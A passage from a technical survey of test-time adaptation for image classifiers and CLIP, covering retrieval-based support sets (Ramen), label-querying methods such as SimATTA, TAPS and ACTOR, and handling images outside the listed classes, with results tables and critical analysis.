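On CIFAR-100-C, 40.9% of the retrieved images had the same corruption as the new image, whereas random retrieval would give 6.7%. The share was 44.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 38.0% on ImageNet-C. On DomainNet, 47.8% came from the same domain as the new image, but random retrieval would give 16.7%, so the share was about three times the chance level, compared with about six times on CIFAR-100-C.

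Even so, more than half of the average support set came from the wrong domain, because embedding similarity is an imperfect guide to the domain. A shortage of suitable images can't be the main reason. Once the queues for CIFAR-100-C are full, each holds 750 images, or about 50 per corruption if the pseudo-labels are spread evenly, and Ramen needs only five. But the mistakes are often mild. Bao and colleagues found that the wrong domains were usually related to the right ones, such as shot noise for Gaussian noise or doodles for sketches, and related domains may call for similar updates.

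They also removed the weights in step 4 to see how much they contribute on CIFAR-100-C:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation without Ramen | 40.1 |
| Ramen without weights | 43.9 |
| With similarity weights only | 45.2 |
| With entropy weights only | 45.2 |
| With both | 46.1 |

Selecting the images adds 3.8 points to this baseline, and weighting them adds another 2.2. Part of the gain therefore comes from favoring confident samples, which EATA's weights already did. Selection without weights beats SAR (42.7%) by only 1.2 points.

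Another ablation tested the two selection rules. In one version, Ramen took random images from each queue instead of similar ones. In another, it searched a single queue for similar images without regard to class. Both changes lowered accuracy. Choosing similar images mainly kept accuracy on mixed streams close to the single-domain level, while balancing the classes consistently improved accuracy in both settings.

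Differences in memory size complicate comparisons between Ramen and the older methods. CIFAR-100-C has 150,000 images, and Ramen's queues can hold 75,000 of them, or half the stream. Bao and colleagues gave NOTE a memory of 100 images, the size of one batch. They found that larger queues generally improved Ramen, with diminishing returns, so some of its lead over NOTE may come from having far more images to choose from. A larger memory would not obviously help NOTE, though, because it adapts to everything it stores.

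### What the stored gradients cost

Without stored gradients, Ramen would have to run its whole support set through the model again for every new image. On CIFAR-100-C, the support set holds five images from each of 100 classes, so each new image would need 500 backward passes. Bao and colleagues found that a run took 14 minutes with stored gradients and 115 hours and 42 minutes without them, about 490 times as long. Accuracy was the same. Tent took just over nine minutes and SAR almost 16.

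Ramen computes a separate gradient for every image in a batch by copying the normalisation layers' scales and shifts for each image. The images can then go through the model together, and each copy receives the gradient of one image. The copies are small compared with the rest of the model, but the procedure still needs about 1,300 MiB of extra memory.

The stored gradients need more. An embedding from ViT-B/16 has 512 numbers, while the gradient for one image has 39,936. At two bytes per number, the full queues take

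$$100 \times 750 \times (512 + 39{,}936) \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 5{,}785 \text{ MiB}$$

Ramen used 14,526 MiB of GPU memory, about twice the 7,290 MiB of plain entropy minimisation. Moving the gradients to ordinary memory reduces GPU use to 8,724 MiB but increases the running time to 47 minutes. Shortening the queues is probably the better first step, since reducing them from 750 to 300 images per class lowered accuracy only slightly.

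Having many classes creates a different difficulty. For ImageNet-C, Bao and colleagues kept the total capacity at 75,000 images, or 75 for each of the 1,000 classes, and retrieved only one image per class. With one image from each queue, the method cannot compare candidates within a class by distance, and they set $\lambda$ to zero.

### Where the support set can fail

Ramen balances predicted classes, and the predictions are often wrong. The seven templates give 37.1% accuracy on mixed CIFAR-100-C images, so almost two thirds of the images that pass through the queues are in the wrong queue. On doodles, nearly seven out of eight are. Taking an equal number of images from each queue therefore mainly prevents the update from favouring whichever class the model predicts most, and doesn't ensure an equal number from each true class.

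Equal numbers per class can be a disadvantage when some of the listed classes are rare or absent. Suppose an operator lists 100 classes but only ten occur in the stream. The other 90 queues can contain only misclassified images, and once each holds at least $k$ of them, these queues supply 90% of every support set. The weights may reduce the influence of these images, since mistakes often have higher entropy, but confident mistakes would keep their influence. *Generalized Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Continuous Dynamic Scenarios* describes a related risk, that a memory can introduce its own label shift by making the model learn whichever classes the memory happens to contain.

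Rarely predicted classes also keep their images for longer. A queue drops its oldest image only when a new one arrives, so a common class may replace all its images many times while a rare one still holds images from the start of the stream. These old images do no harm if the domains stay thoroughly mixed. But if the camera has moved or the season has changed, a rare class's images may all come from domains that no longer occur, leaving the search with none from the current domain to retrieve for that class.

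At the start of the stream, every queue is short. To have five images from each of 15 corruptions in each of 100 queues, Ramen needs at least 7,500 images, and considerably more in practice because predictions are uneven. Until then, it has to fill its support sets with images from other domains or make them smaller. This phase is brief in a benchmark of 150,000 images, so the reported averages hardly reflect it, but it would last for the whole stream if a user had only a few hundred photographs to sort.

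Bao and colleagues did not test Ramen on images from outside the listed classes or on adversarial images, which are crafted to cause harm. The paper's appendix mentions streams with irrelevant images only as a related setting that other researchers study. This leaves an important part of the design untested, because Ramen has no threshold for entering the memory. Any image goes into the queue for its predicted class, along with its gradient. The reset erases the image's effect on the weights after each prediction, but the image remains available for retrieval until $K$ newer ones have pushed it out.

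## Which images are worth a human label?

Every selection rule described so far relies on the model's own outputs, so it can correct a mistake only if some of those outputs contradict the mistake. For example, the prediction for a crop of the fox's head may differ from the prediction for the whole photograph. But if CLIP confidently classifies a certain kind of fox as a cat in every crop and every similar photograph, no output contradicts the mistake. A method might still detect that these images form a separate group, but it couldn't determine the group's correct name.

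A human label supplies the missing name. Gui and colleagues also argue for labels on theoretical grounds, citing earlier proofs that a model cannot generalise to a new distribution without extra information. But most methods use their labels on uncertain images, so they never query the confident mistakes that need a label most. Labels can help with those mistakes only indirectly, by changing how the model treats similar images.

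### How querying a stream differs from ordinary active learning

In ordinary active learning, all the unlabelled images are available from the start. The model picks some, a human labels them, the model retrains, and the cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out. The model can compare every candidate with every other, and can pick in a later round any image it skipped.

At test time, as Sarkar, Chakrabartty and Bhanja (2025) explain in *TAPS*, each image arrives once, and the method has to decide whether to request a label without knowing what will follow. If it asks too readily, it uses up its label budget before the hardest images arrive. If it waits, the labels come too late to help much, since a label for the last image in a stream cannot improve any prediction. Gui and colleagues' SimATTA has a slightly easier task because it chooses from a batch of perhaps 100 images, whereas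 TAPS takes one image at a time.

A fair evaluation also has to record the model's prediction before the label arrives. Suppose a method requests labels for 10% of the images and would have classified 40% of those correctly. Counting the human labels as its predictions would raise its accuracy by six points even if the model had learned nothing. TAPS therefore predicts first and uses the label only for later images. An operator who can wait for the label may prefer to use the human answer, as Sarkar and colleagues suggest for cases such as medical diagnosis.

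### SimATTA labels unfamiliar images

SimATTA continues to train a conventional classifier during use, and comes with an analysis of how much the labels should help. The simplest version treats the original training data as one domain and all the test images as another. Out of $N$ labelled images, a share $\lambda_0$ comes from the original data, and training gives that data a total weight of $w_0$. The error on the test domain then exceeds that of the best possible classifier of the same type by at most

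$$w_0 A + B\sqrt{\frac{w_0^2}{\lambda_0} + \frac{(1-w_0)^2}{1-\lambda_0}}$$

with high probability. $A$ mainly reflects how different the two domains are, and $B$ shrinks as $N$ grows. The first term is the price of learning from the wrong domain. The second is the price of learning from a limited sample, and it is lowest, at exactly $B$, when every image counts equally ($w_0 = \lambda_0$).

Without any test labels, both $w_0$ and $\lambda_0$ are 1 and the bound is $A + B$. If a tenth of the labelled images come from the test domain and all count equally, the bound falls to $0.9A + B$. Giving the test images slightly more weight lowers it a little further, because the square root hardly changes near its minimum. This is why Gui and colleagues can prove that labelled test images always tighten the bound. A tighter bound doesn't guarantee a lower error, because the error can rise and still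 stay below the bound. The bound depends on how many test images have labels, not which ones, so the choice of images has to be based on experiments.

The matching bound for the original domain contains $(1-w_0)A$, so weight on the new images can make the model forget the old ones. SimATTA has no access to the original data, so it uses confident test images instead. Gui and colleagues tested this on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. Fine-tuning on confident (low-entropy) images better preserved performance on the original domain, while uncertain (high-entropy) images helped more on the test domains. A model fine-tuned on 300 low-entropy images had a loss of 0.06 on the original domain and 1.88 on the test domains. With 300 high-entropy images, the losses were 0.85 and 0.77.

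For each batch, SimATTA does the following:

1. Classify every image.
2. Collect the images for which the original, unadapted model has low entropy, and use its predictions as their labels.
3. Group the high-entropy images with the images that a human labelled earlier, according to their features.
4. For every group that contains no labelled image yet, ask a human to label its most central member.
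5. Train on both collections, weighted by their sizes.

Grouping keeps the annotator from labeling ten nearly identical sketches. The number of new groups depends on how much the stream has changed, so SimATTA can't set the number of labels per batch in advance.

Step 2 is the weak point because the model trains on its own confident mistakes, which Gui and colleagues acknowledge may reinforce them. They suggest correcting the model's predictions on some low-entropy images as a possible alternative, but doubt that this would be worth the human labels it would need.

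With photographs as the original domain and at most 300 labels, SimATTA averaged 83.8% accuracy on the other three PACS domains after adaptation, compared with 62.5% for recomputing the normalisation statistics without labels. Labelling 300 randomly chosen images gave 82.1%, and using CLUE to choose the images gave 85.2%. Random selection and CLUE could draw on the complete test set, while SimATTA had to choose from a stream, but the small differences among the three suggest that having labels mattered much more than choosing them well.

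### Conformal prediction in place of entropy

Entropy has no natural cut-off between certain and uncertain. Conformal prediction offers a more principled measure, a set of plausible classes with a stated chance of containing the true one. It requires a small labelled calibration set. Each calibration image's score is one minus the probability that the model gives its true class, and $\tau$ is a high quantile of these scores. The set for a new image contains every class whose score, one minus its probability, is at most $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 0.9 and the model gives "cat" 0.55, "fox" 0.40 and "dog" 0.05, the set contains "cat" and "fox". With a quantile of about 80%, the sets contain the true class at least 80% of the time, provided that the calibration and test images come from the same distribution.

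A distribution shift breaks that condition, so *CPATTA* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the calibration weights as the stream goes on, using the share of sets that contain the model's own prediction. This brings back some of the circularity that labels should remove, since a confident mistake counts as a success. On PACS and VLCS, another multi-domain dataset, the share had a correlation of 0.985 or higher with the true coverage, but Shi and colleagues don't claim the classical guarantee.

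CPATTA replaces the hard boundary of the set with a graded score and sends the least certain images to the annotator. On PACS, 66% of its human labels went to images that the model had misclassified, compared with 48% for SimATTA. Its accuracy during the stream was 75.3%, compared with 66.0% for SimATTA. Random selection within CPATTA gave 68.2%, so the choice of images mattered more here than in the SimATTA experiments. The calibration set for PACS had 350 labelled images, more than the test-time budget of 300 labels. Giving SimATTA the same images as extra training data raised its accuracy only to 66.9%, so the additional labels evidently don't account for all of CPATTA's advantage.

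### TAPS sets a moving threshold

TAPS applies label queries to CLIP. It builds on PromptAlign, a label-free method that tunes prompts in both encoders, and adds a buffer of up to 150 labelled images. For each test image, it goes through these steps:

1. Make TPT's 64 views, keep the most confident tenth and compute the entropy $H$ of their combined prediction.
2. Take one gradient step on the prompts. The loss is $H$ plus the cross-entropy on the buffer, which is low when the model gives the human labels a high probability.
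3. Classify the image.
4. If $H$ is above the current threshold, request a label and add the image to the buffer.

The threshold is 2 for the first 30 images. After that it follows the stream:

$$\tau_t = \hat\mu_t + z\,\hat\sigma_t$$

where $\hat\mu_t$ and $\hat\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entropies so far. The usual value of $z$ is about 1.64, which only 5% of a normal distribution exceeds. If TAPS has already queried 5% of the images or more, it switches to 1.96, which 2.5% exceeds. With a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the thresholds are 1.72 and 1.88, so an image with an entropy of 1.8 gets a label only if the method is within its budget.

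Sarkar and colleagues prove that the share of queries converges to 5%, but they assume that the entropies are independent and normally distributed. Real entropies cannot fall below zero and often have a long upper tail. If they followed an exponential distribution, 7.1% would exceed the lower threshold and 5.2% the higher one, so TAPS would permanently query slightly more than 5%. The rule never stops the queries altogether, so it does not guarantee that their share stays within 5%.

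When the buffer is full, TAPS removes an image from the class with the most entries. It chooses the image with the lowest cross-entropy because the model has the least left to learn from it. If several classes tie for the most entries, TAPS picks the one with the lowest average cross-entropy. For example, if a buffer of six holds three foxes, two cats and a dog, the next image replaces the fox that the model most confidently labels as a fox. These rules have limited effect on some datasets. Five per cent of the DTD texture dataset is only 85 images, so the buffer never fills. On two ImageNet variants, the buffer holds 75 images for 1,000 classes, so a balanced buffer has at most one image per class.

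Sarkar and colleagues motivate the method with a small test. They ran TPT as usual but skipped the update for the 1% of images with the highest entropy. Accuracy rose from 47.75% to 47.80% on DTD, and by 0.03 to 0.06 points on cars, pets and food. They interpret this as evidence that entropy minimisation reinforces errors on uncertain images. That may be right, but the test barely supports it, because the gain amounts to one image of 1,692 on DTD and about two images on pets.

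The main results are modest too:

| Method | Ten fine-grained sets (%) | Four natural shifts (%) | Satellite images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 63.58 | 57.20 | 42.01 |
| PromptAlign, no labels | 66.92 | 63.42 | 47.86 |
| TAPS, 5% labels | 67.40 | 63.64 | 50.74 |

PromptAlign is the right baseline, and the labels improve on it by 0.48 points in the first comparison and 0.22 points on the natural shifts. Satellite images (EuroSAT) account for about 60% of the first gain, while accuracy on cars and pets fell slightly. For the natural shifts, Sarkar and colleagues set the weight of the labelled loss separately for each dataset, from 0.15 to 1. A user without a labelled validation set could not do that, and this tuning could matter for a gain as small as 0.22 points.

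The labels may have too little influence. Each one only contributes to a loss that updates a few prompt vectors shared by all classes. Labeling 10% of the images instead of 5% did not improve the average over four datasets, which Sarkar and colleagues attribute to the small buffer. They kept the buffer small because TAPS processes the stored images again at every step. Even with a small buffer, TAPS took 0.63 seconds per image, compared with 0.41 for PromptAlign.

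### ACTOR leaves the model frozen

*Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (Bang, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACTOR, which uses human labels without training on them. ACTOR is added to a base method, which can be zero-shot CLIP or any label-free method. It stores each labelled image's embedding and later uses the label to overrule the base method's prediction for similar images. Each label becomes available only after a delay, which is one image in the main experiments.

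ACTOR first checks the entropy of the base prediction and accepts the prediction if the entropy is below 0.2. Otherwise it looks up the two labelled images most similar to the new one. It outputs their label if they agree and are close enough:

$$\mathbb{1}[y_1 = y_2]\cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z \cdot z_1 + z \cdot z_2\big) > 0.85$$

Here $z$ is the new image's embedding, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the embeddings of its two neighbours, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are their labels. If the test fails and some budget remains, ACTOR outputs the base prediction and requests a label. It also does this at the start, until it has at least five labelled images.

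Once the budget is gone, the rule becomes looser. If the neighbours fail the test, ACTOR still outputs the nearest image's label, provided that the base method ranks this class among its top five. Suppose the base predicts "cat" for each of the following images. The values are invented, and the similarities are cosines:

| Entropy | Budget left | Two nearest labelled images | Output | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
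| 0.10 | yes | not consulted | cat | no |
| 0.70 | yes | only three in memory so far | cat | yes |
| 0.70 | yes | fox (0.92), fox (0.88) | fox | no |
| 0.70 | yes | fox (0.95), cat (0.93) | cat | yes |
| 0.70 | yes | fox (0.86), fox (0.80) | cat | yes |
| 0.70 | no | fox (0.70), dog (0.66); fox ranks second | fox | no |
| 0.70 | no | lorry (0.64), dog (0.61); lorry ranks ninth | cat | no |

The fifth image fails because its average similarity is only 0.83. The sixth would fail both parts of the test, yet ACTOR changes its prediction to "fox" based on one distant neighbour. EuroSAT has ten classes, so the top-five condition excludes only half of them.

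This looser rule probably applies to most of the stream. ACTOR doesn't spread out its queries as TAPS does, but requests a label for every uncertain image that it can't resolve from memory. If those make up 60% of the early images, a budget of 10% runs out after a sixth of the stream. This matters little in these experiments, because the order is random and early images resemble later ones. But if foggy images appeared only in the second half, no labels would be left for them. Someone could also use up the budget deliberately by filling the start of the stream with confusing images.

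The first row of the table shows how ACTOR treats confident mistakes. With two plausible classes, an entropy of 0.2 corresponds to a probability of about 95%. ACTOR never corrects a prediction more confident than that, even if the labelled images around it are all foxes.

### What the labels add to accuracy

Bang and colleagues used the same thresholds everywhere and a budget of 10% of each test set. These are their results for ViT-B/16:

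| Method | Ten datasets (%) | Four natural shifts (%) | ImageNet-V2 alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 61.94 | 58.47 | 59.80 |
| with ACTOR | 70.67 | 60.54 | 59.69 |
| TPT | 64.16 | 60.25 | 63.20 |
| with ACTOR | 69.27 | 61.32 | 61.94 |
| TDA | 68.14 | 64.01 | 64.41 |
| with ACTOR | 72.66 | 65.28 | 64.54 |

ACTOR's average gain over the ten datasets is large, but the gains vary widely. On EuroSAT, ACTOR raised zero-shot accuracy from 44.25% to 80.63%. On the other nine datasets, gains averaged 5.7 points and ranged from 0.9 on food to 16.5 on flowers. TDA, which stores past images under their predicted classes, achieves part of this gain without any labels.

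The claim that ACTOR consistently improves its base methods does not hold on ImageNet-V2, where accuracy fell in six of ten comparisons across base methods and encoders, mostly by less than 0.4 points. With TPT it fell by 1.26 points, but the standard deviation between runs was 1.49. A likely reason for the drops is that ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images in 1,000 classes, so the budget allows only one label per class on average. If the labels fell on classes at random, only about a quarter of the classes would have the two labelled images that the agreement test needs, even after ACTOR had used its whole budget. Most changes would then come from the looser rule. ImageNet-Sketch has the same number of classes but five times as many images, and zero-shot accuracy rose by 6.2 points there.

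How ACTOR uses the labels matters as well. Bang and colleagues fixed the queried images and varied only the rule for reusing their labels, with TDA as the base and five datasets. They also measured harm, the share of changed predictions that had been correct before:

| Rule | Accuracy (%) | Harm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TDA without labels | 65.31 | – |
| Label of the nearest image | 67.00 | 14.98 |
| Majority among the five nearest | 67.22 | 13.68 |
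| Closeness test only | 67.30 | 13.56 |
| Agreement test only | 68.78 | 11.99 |
| Both tests | 69.50 | 5.28 |

Even the crudest rule gains 1.7 points, and the two tests together add another 2.5. Requiring agreement from a third labelled image makes corrections even more accurate, but ACTOR then makes fewer of them, so overall accuracy falls.

The thresholds may not suit every model. On EuroSAT, ACTOR raised the accuracy of SigLIP, another CLIP-type model, only from 33.88% to 34.30%, even though SigLIP had many errors to correct and the budget was again 10%. SigLIP's entropies or similarities may lie in a different range from CLIP's, in which case a cut-off of 0.2 or 0.85 would select quite different images.

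### Comparing fairly with label-free methods

Comparing ACTOR with its base method shows the combined effect of the labels and ACTOR, but not whether ACTOR uses labels well, since the base method gets none. The same applies to TAPS and PromptAlign. Gui and colleagues did give their baselines labels. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, a smaller relative of ImageNet-C, SimATTA reached 28.9% with about 4,000 labels, while Tent reached 12.2% with 4,500 random ones. But Tent wasn't designed to learn from labels, so this is not a demanding test.

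Bang and colleagues made a harder comparison with CoOp, a standard method for learning prompts from labelled images. They trained two versions on the same images that ACTOR had queried. Online-CoOp takes one gradient step per label, and Replay-CoOp trains repeatedly on the accumulated labels.

| Method | Ten datasets (%) | Four natural shifts (%) | All 15 datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 61.94 | 58.47 | 61.12 |
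| Online-CoOp | 67.43 | 58.61 | 65.15 |
| Replay-CoOp | 69.03 | 56.24 | 65.20 |
| ACTOR | 70.67 | 60.54 | 67.65 |

The last column also includes ImageNet. On the ten datasets, Replay-CoOp gains 7.1 points over zero-shot CLIP and ACTOR gains 8.7, so access to labels accounts for most of ACTOR's improvement. ACTOR has a clearer advantage on the natural shifts, where Replay-CoOp does worse than zero-shot CLIP. The ranking also varies by dataset. Online-CoOp beats ACTOR on ImageNet by 68.50% to 65.90%, and Replay-CoOp beats it on aircraft, cars, textures and ImageNet-V2.

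A linear classifier fitted to the stored embeddings would be another natural baseline, and probably a strong one on EuroSAT. The budget there is 810 labels for ten classes, or 81 per class, which is close to ordinary supervised learning. Radford and colleagues found that a linear classifier needed only four labels per class to match zero-shot CLIP on average.

### What a 10% budget costs

Ten per cent sounds small, but it grows with the stream. On ImageNet it means 5,000 labels, or almost 14 hours of work at ten seconds each, and choosing among 1,000 classes may well take longer. Multiplying the accuracy gains over zero-shot CLIP by the size of each test set shows how many additional correct predictions this work produced, assuming that ACTOR spent its full budget:

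| Test set | Labels | Additional correct predictions | Per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 810 | 2,947 | 3.6 |
| Flowers | 246 | 405 | 1.6 |
| DTD (textures) | 169 | 124 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 5,089 | 3,175 | 0.6 |
| ImageNet | 5,000 | 1,190 | 0.2 |
| Food | 3,030 | 270 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,000 | −11 | 0.0 |

The alternative is to use each human label directly as the prediction for the image just labelled. If the model is right about 40% of the queried images, this corrects an average of 0.6 predictions per label. ACTOR does much better than that on EuroSAT and flowers, about as well on textures and sketches, and worse on the last three. If the decision can wait for the annotator, the operator can both correct that image and use its label to adapt the model. If it can't wait, a label is worth requesting mainly when many similar images will follow, which is more likely with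 few classes and a long stream. The labelling cost per image would fall as the stream grew if the number of labels were fixed, but not if they were a fixed percentage of the images.

ACTOR added less than a millisecond of computation per image to every base method, because looking up neighbours requires no training.

Bang and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving as the budget grew towards 10% on the three datasets they tested. This differs from the result for TAPS, perhaps because ACTOR keeps every label instead of replacing old ones.

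They also delayed the labels by up to 1,000 images, using CLIP's ResNet-50. Accuracy with TDA stayed around 43% on ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50,889 images, but fell from about 46% to 42% on DTD, removing most or all of the benefit. A delay of 1,000 images is 59% of DTD's stream, so many predictions come before the first label. Long delays can also make the algorithm less selective, because it queries every uncertain image until five labels have returned. With a delay of 500, it could use DTD's entire budget of 169 labels on the first 169 uncertain images before receiving any labels.

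In practice, the delay depends on the annotator's working hours as well as on how fast images arrive. If a camera takes one picture per second, an answer that takes 17 minutes arrives about 1,000 images late. If an expert reviews the queries the next morning, the labels can only help with the next day's images.

### When the annotator is wrong

These methods assume the human label is correct. Bang and colleagues warn that ACTOR may do worse with noisy labels, and Shi and colleagues leave annotation errors to future work. Annotators probably make more errors on the queried images than they do on average, because many of the images that are difficult for the model, such as blurred pictures or similar aircraft, are difficult for people too.

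ACTOR's agreement test gives some protection against labelling errors. Suppose an annotator calls one fox in ten a cat, and a new fox has two labelled foxes as its nearest neighbours. If the errors are independent, both labels are "fox" in 81% of cases, both are "cat" in 1%, and they disagree in 18%. When they agree, they are wrong only 1.2% of the time, compared with 10% for a single neighbour. Assuming independence is optimistic, since an annotator who doesn't know a species will mislabel it every time.

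The protection also weakens when the budget runs out, because the looser rule relies on the nearest label alone and checks only that the class is among the model's top five. Annotators and models tend to confuse the same classes, so a fox mislabelled as a cat would usually pass.

The eviction rule in TAPS increases the harm from wrong labels. It removes the image with the lowest cross-entropy from the largest class. A fox labelled "cat" has a high cross-entropy as long as the model correctly classifies it as a fox, so the rule keeps it and removes correctly labelled cats. While the fox is in the buffer, every gradient step pulls the prompts towards the wrong label, and this effect weakens only as the model starts to predict "cat" for that image.

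## What happens when images belong to none of the listed classes?

When the model calls a fox a cat, an annotator can correct the label as long as "fox" is on the list of classes. A model that sorts roadside camera images into cars, lorries and motorcycles will also receive images of bicycles and deer, which no label on its list fits. Most of the methods described so far assume that every image belongs to a listed class.

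### Three problems called noise

Papers on test-time adaptation use the word "noise" for three different problems. The first is a corrupted image of a listed class, such as a car in fog or under heavy grain. It has a correct label, which adaptation is supposed to help the model find. The second is an image, however sharp, of something outside the list, such as a bicycle. The third is an image with no content, such as random dots from a broken sensor. The model should learn from the first kind and reject the other two.

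*Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) defines a "noisy sample" as any image whose class isn't on the operator's list, regardless of what CLIP saw in training. For example, a photo of a bicycle is noisy if the list doesn't include bicycles, even though CLIP has surely seen many of them.

### How a bicycle becomes a motorcycle

The softmax divides all the probability among the listed classes, even when the image belongs to none of them. Suppose an image of a bicycle has cosine similarities of 0.23 to "motorcycle", 0.20 to "car" and 0.19 to "lorry". At CLIP's scale of 100, the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. An image of a real motorcycle with similarities of 0.31, 0.28 and 0.27 gets the same probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between similarities. The entropy is 0.27 in both cases, so the bicycle would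 pass EATA's confidence filter, which keeps samples with entropy below 0.44 when there are three classes.

The wrong pseudo-label can then affect later images through Tent's weights, TDA's memory or Ramen's queues. If TDA stores the bicycle under "motorcycle", for example, the next bicycle gets a higher "motorcycle" score.

### SoTTA screens the stream for a conventional classifier

*SoTTA* (Gong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured how much images from outside the listed classes harm a ResNet-18 adapting to CIFAR-10-C. The researchers shuffled such images into the stream, including everyday photographs of other classes, handwritten digits, random noise and deliberately crafted images. Tent's accuracy on images from the listed classes fell from 81.0% to 52.1%, below the unadapted model's 57.7%.

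SoTTA (screening-out test-time adaptation) is based on two patterns in how a model classifies images from outside the listed classes. The less these images resembled those from the listed classes, the less confident the model was about them. The model also tended to assign them to a few classes, which skews any update based on them. SoTTA therefore keeps a memory of 64 images, admits an image only if its highest class probability exceeds a threshold, and, like NOTE, balances the memory by predicted class. The model adapts to this memory with the same sharpness-aware loss as SAR.

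The choice of loss matters because some irrelevant images are still selected. On a stream of 10,000 images from the listed classes and 10,000 images of random noise, plain entropy minimisation quickly made the model confident about the noise images, which shrank their gradients, while accuracy on the listed classes fell. With the sharpness-aware loss, the gradients of the noise images stayed large and accuracy on the listed classes rose.

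SoTTA reached 80.0% accuracy with random noise in the stream. Without the noise, it reached 82.2%, compared with 82.4% for the best competing method. But SoTTA filters only the images the model learns from. It still assigns every image a listed class, so a bicycle would be labelled a motorcycle if the list included motorcycles but not bicycles.

### A threshold for CLIP

Cao and colleagues require the model to decide, as each image arrives, whether it belongs to the list, and to classify it only if it does. They report two accuracies. $\text{Acc}_S$ is the share of listed images that the model accepts and classifies correctly, so a wrongly rejected image counts as an error. $\text{Acc}_N$ is the share of out-of-list images that it rejects. They combine the two in a harmonic mean:

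$$\text{Acc}_H = \frac{2\,\text{Acc}_S\,\text{Acc}_N}{\text{Acc}_S + \text{Acc}_N}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, and a model that accepts everything gets zero.

The benchmark uses CLIP's ViT-B/16 and pairs 11 datasets of listed classes with six other sources, such as images of house numbers, textures and scenes, for 44 pairs in total. In the main tests, half of the images in the stream belong to none of the listed classes.

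Cao and colleagues accept an image if its highest class probability is above a threshold. A fixed threshold would not suit every dataset, so they recompute it from the last 512 scores, choosing the value that minimises the variance of the scores above it plus the variance of those below it. This works well if the scores of images from listed classes and those of other images form two separate groups.

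The rule splits the images into two groups even when all of them belong to listed classes. Suppose their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A threshold $t$ then leaves variances of $(1-t)^2/12$ above it and $t^2/12$ below it. Their sum is lowest at $t = 0.5$, so the rule rejects half of the images when it should reject none. On ImageNet without any out-of-list images, frozen CLIP with this threshold reached 47.68%. Plain CLIP, which rejects nothing, reached 66.72% in the benchmark from Huang and colleagues. The prompts differ slightly, but most of the 19-point gap must be due to rejected images.

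### What a stricter threshold costs

Images in fog or heavy grain tend to get low scores too, so a threshold that keeps out bicycles also keeps out foggy cars. Suppose a stream has 600 clear listed images, 200 foggy listed images and 200 out-of-list images. Of the images it accepts, CLIP correctly classifies 95% of the clear ones and 60% of the foggy ones. With invented acceptance rates, three thresholds might compare as follows:

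| Threshold | Clear accepted | Foggy accepted | Out-of-list accepted | $\text{Acc}_S$ (%) | $\text{Acc}_N$ (%) | $\text{Acc}_H$ (%) | Whole stream handled correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 594 | 180 | 100 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 62.7 | 77.2 |
| Middle | 570 | 130 | 50 | 77.4 | 75.0 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| High | 510 | 60 | 16 | 65.1 | 92.0 | 76.2 | 70.5 |

Moving from the low threshold to the high one keeps out another 84 out-of-list images but also loses 120 foggy and 84 clear ones. If the method adapts to every image it accepts, foggy images fall from 21% to 10% of the images it learns from, even though it needs them to adapt to fog.

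The middle and high thresholds have the same harmonic mean, although the high one gets 65 more images wrong. This is because the harmonic mean gives equal weight to accuracy on images from listed classes and accuracy on those from outside the list, while only a fifth of the images in this stream are from outside the list. An operator who expects few such images should therefore choose a lower threshold than the one with the best harmonic mean.

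One way to ease the conflict is to use a lenient threshold for deciding which images to classify and a strict one for deciding which to learn from. Users would then get answers for more of the images of cars in fog, but the model would still learn mostly from clear images.

### Existing methods compared with frozen CLIP

Cao and colleagues gave Tent, SoTTA and TPT the same score and threshold as frozen CLIP, and let them adapt only to the images that passed. The table shows the results on ImageNet, including those of their own method, AdaND, for different shares of out-of-list images, averaged over four sources. The clean stream has no out-of-list images, so its column gives $\text{Acc}_S$, while the other columns give the harmonic mean.

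| Method | Clean stream, $\text{Acc}_S$ (%) | 25% out-of-list (%) | 50% out-of-list (%) | 75% out-of-list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | 47.68 | 63.66 | 64.77 | 65.50 |
| Tent | 49.86 | 63.43 | 57.66 | 45.89 |
| SoTTA | 49.82 | 61.63 | 59.47 | 54.68 |
| TPT | 46.12 | 62.91 | 64.25 | 65.21 |
| AdaND | 63.96 | 72.62 | 73.09 | 71.52 |

On the clean stream, Tent and SoTTA improve on frozen CLIP by about two points. When the stream contains any out-of-list images, all three existing methods do worse than frozen CLIP, and Tent and SoTTA fall further behind as the share of such images grows.

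Results varied more on the other datasets. When 50% of the images belonged to none of the listed classes, Tent beat frozen CLIP on three of the 11 datasets, TPT on one and SoTTA on six. SoTTA's largest gain was on CIFAR-100, where it reached 68.34%, compared with 60.61% for frozen CLIP. On ImageNet, TDA scored 64.84%, almost the same as frozen CLIP.

### Why a few mistakes spread

To find the cause, Cao and colleagues varied which images the methods adapted to, using CIFAR-10 for the listed classes. Frozen CLIP had a harmonic mean of 86.47%.

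| Images used for adaptation | Tent (%) | SoTTA (%) | TPT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only listed images, chosen by true label | 89.34 | 89.71 | 88.20 |
| Images that pass the threshold | 77.78 | 86.88 | 85.72 |
| All images | 69.41 | 85.50 | 80.92 |

With perfect screening, all three methods beat the frozen model. So adaptation can help, but the threshold lets through enough out-of-list images to cancel the benefit or make the methods worse than the frozen model.

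Tent's damage is almost entirely to detection. When the out-of-list images were house numbers, its accuracy on listed images rose from 83.55% to 87.18%, but its detection accuracy fell from 98.39% to 52.90%. Minimising entropy raises the highest class probability, which is also the detection score, so house numbers wrongly accepted as listed images end up with scores more like those of listed images.

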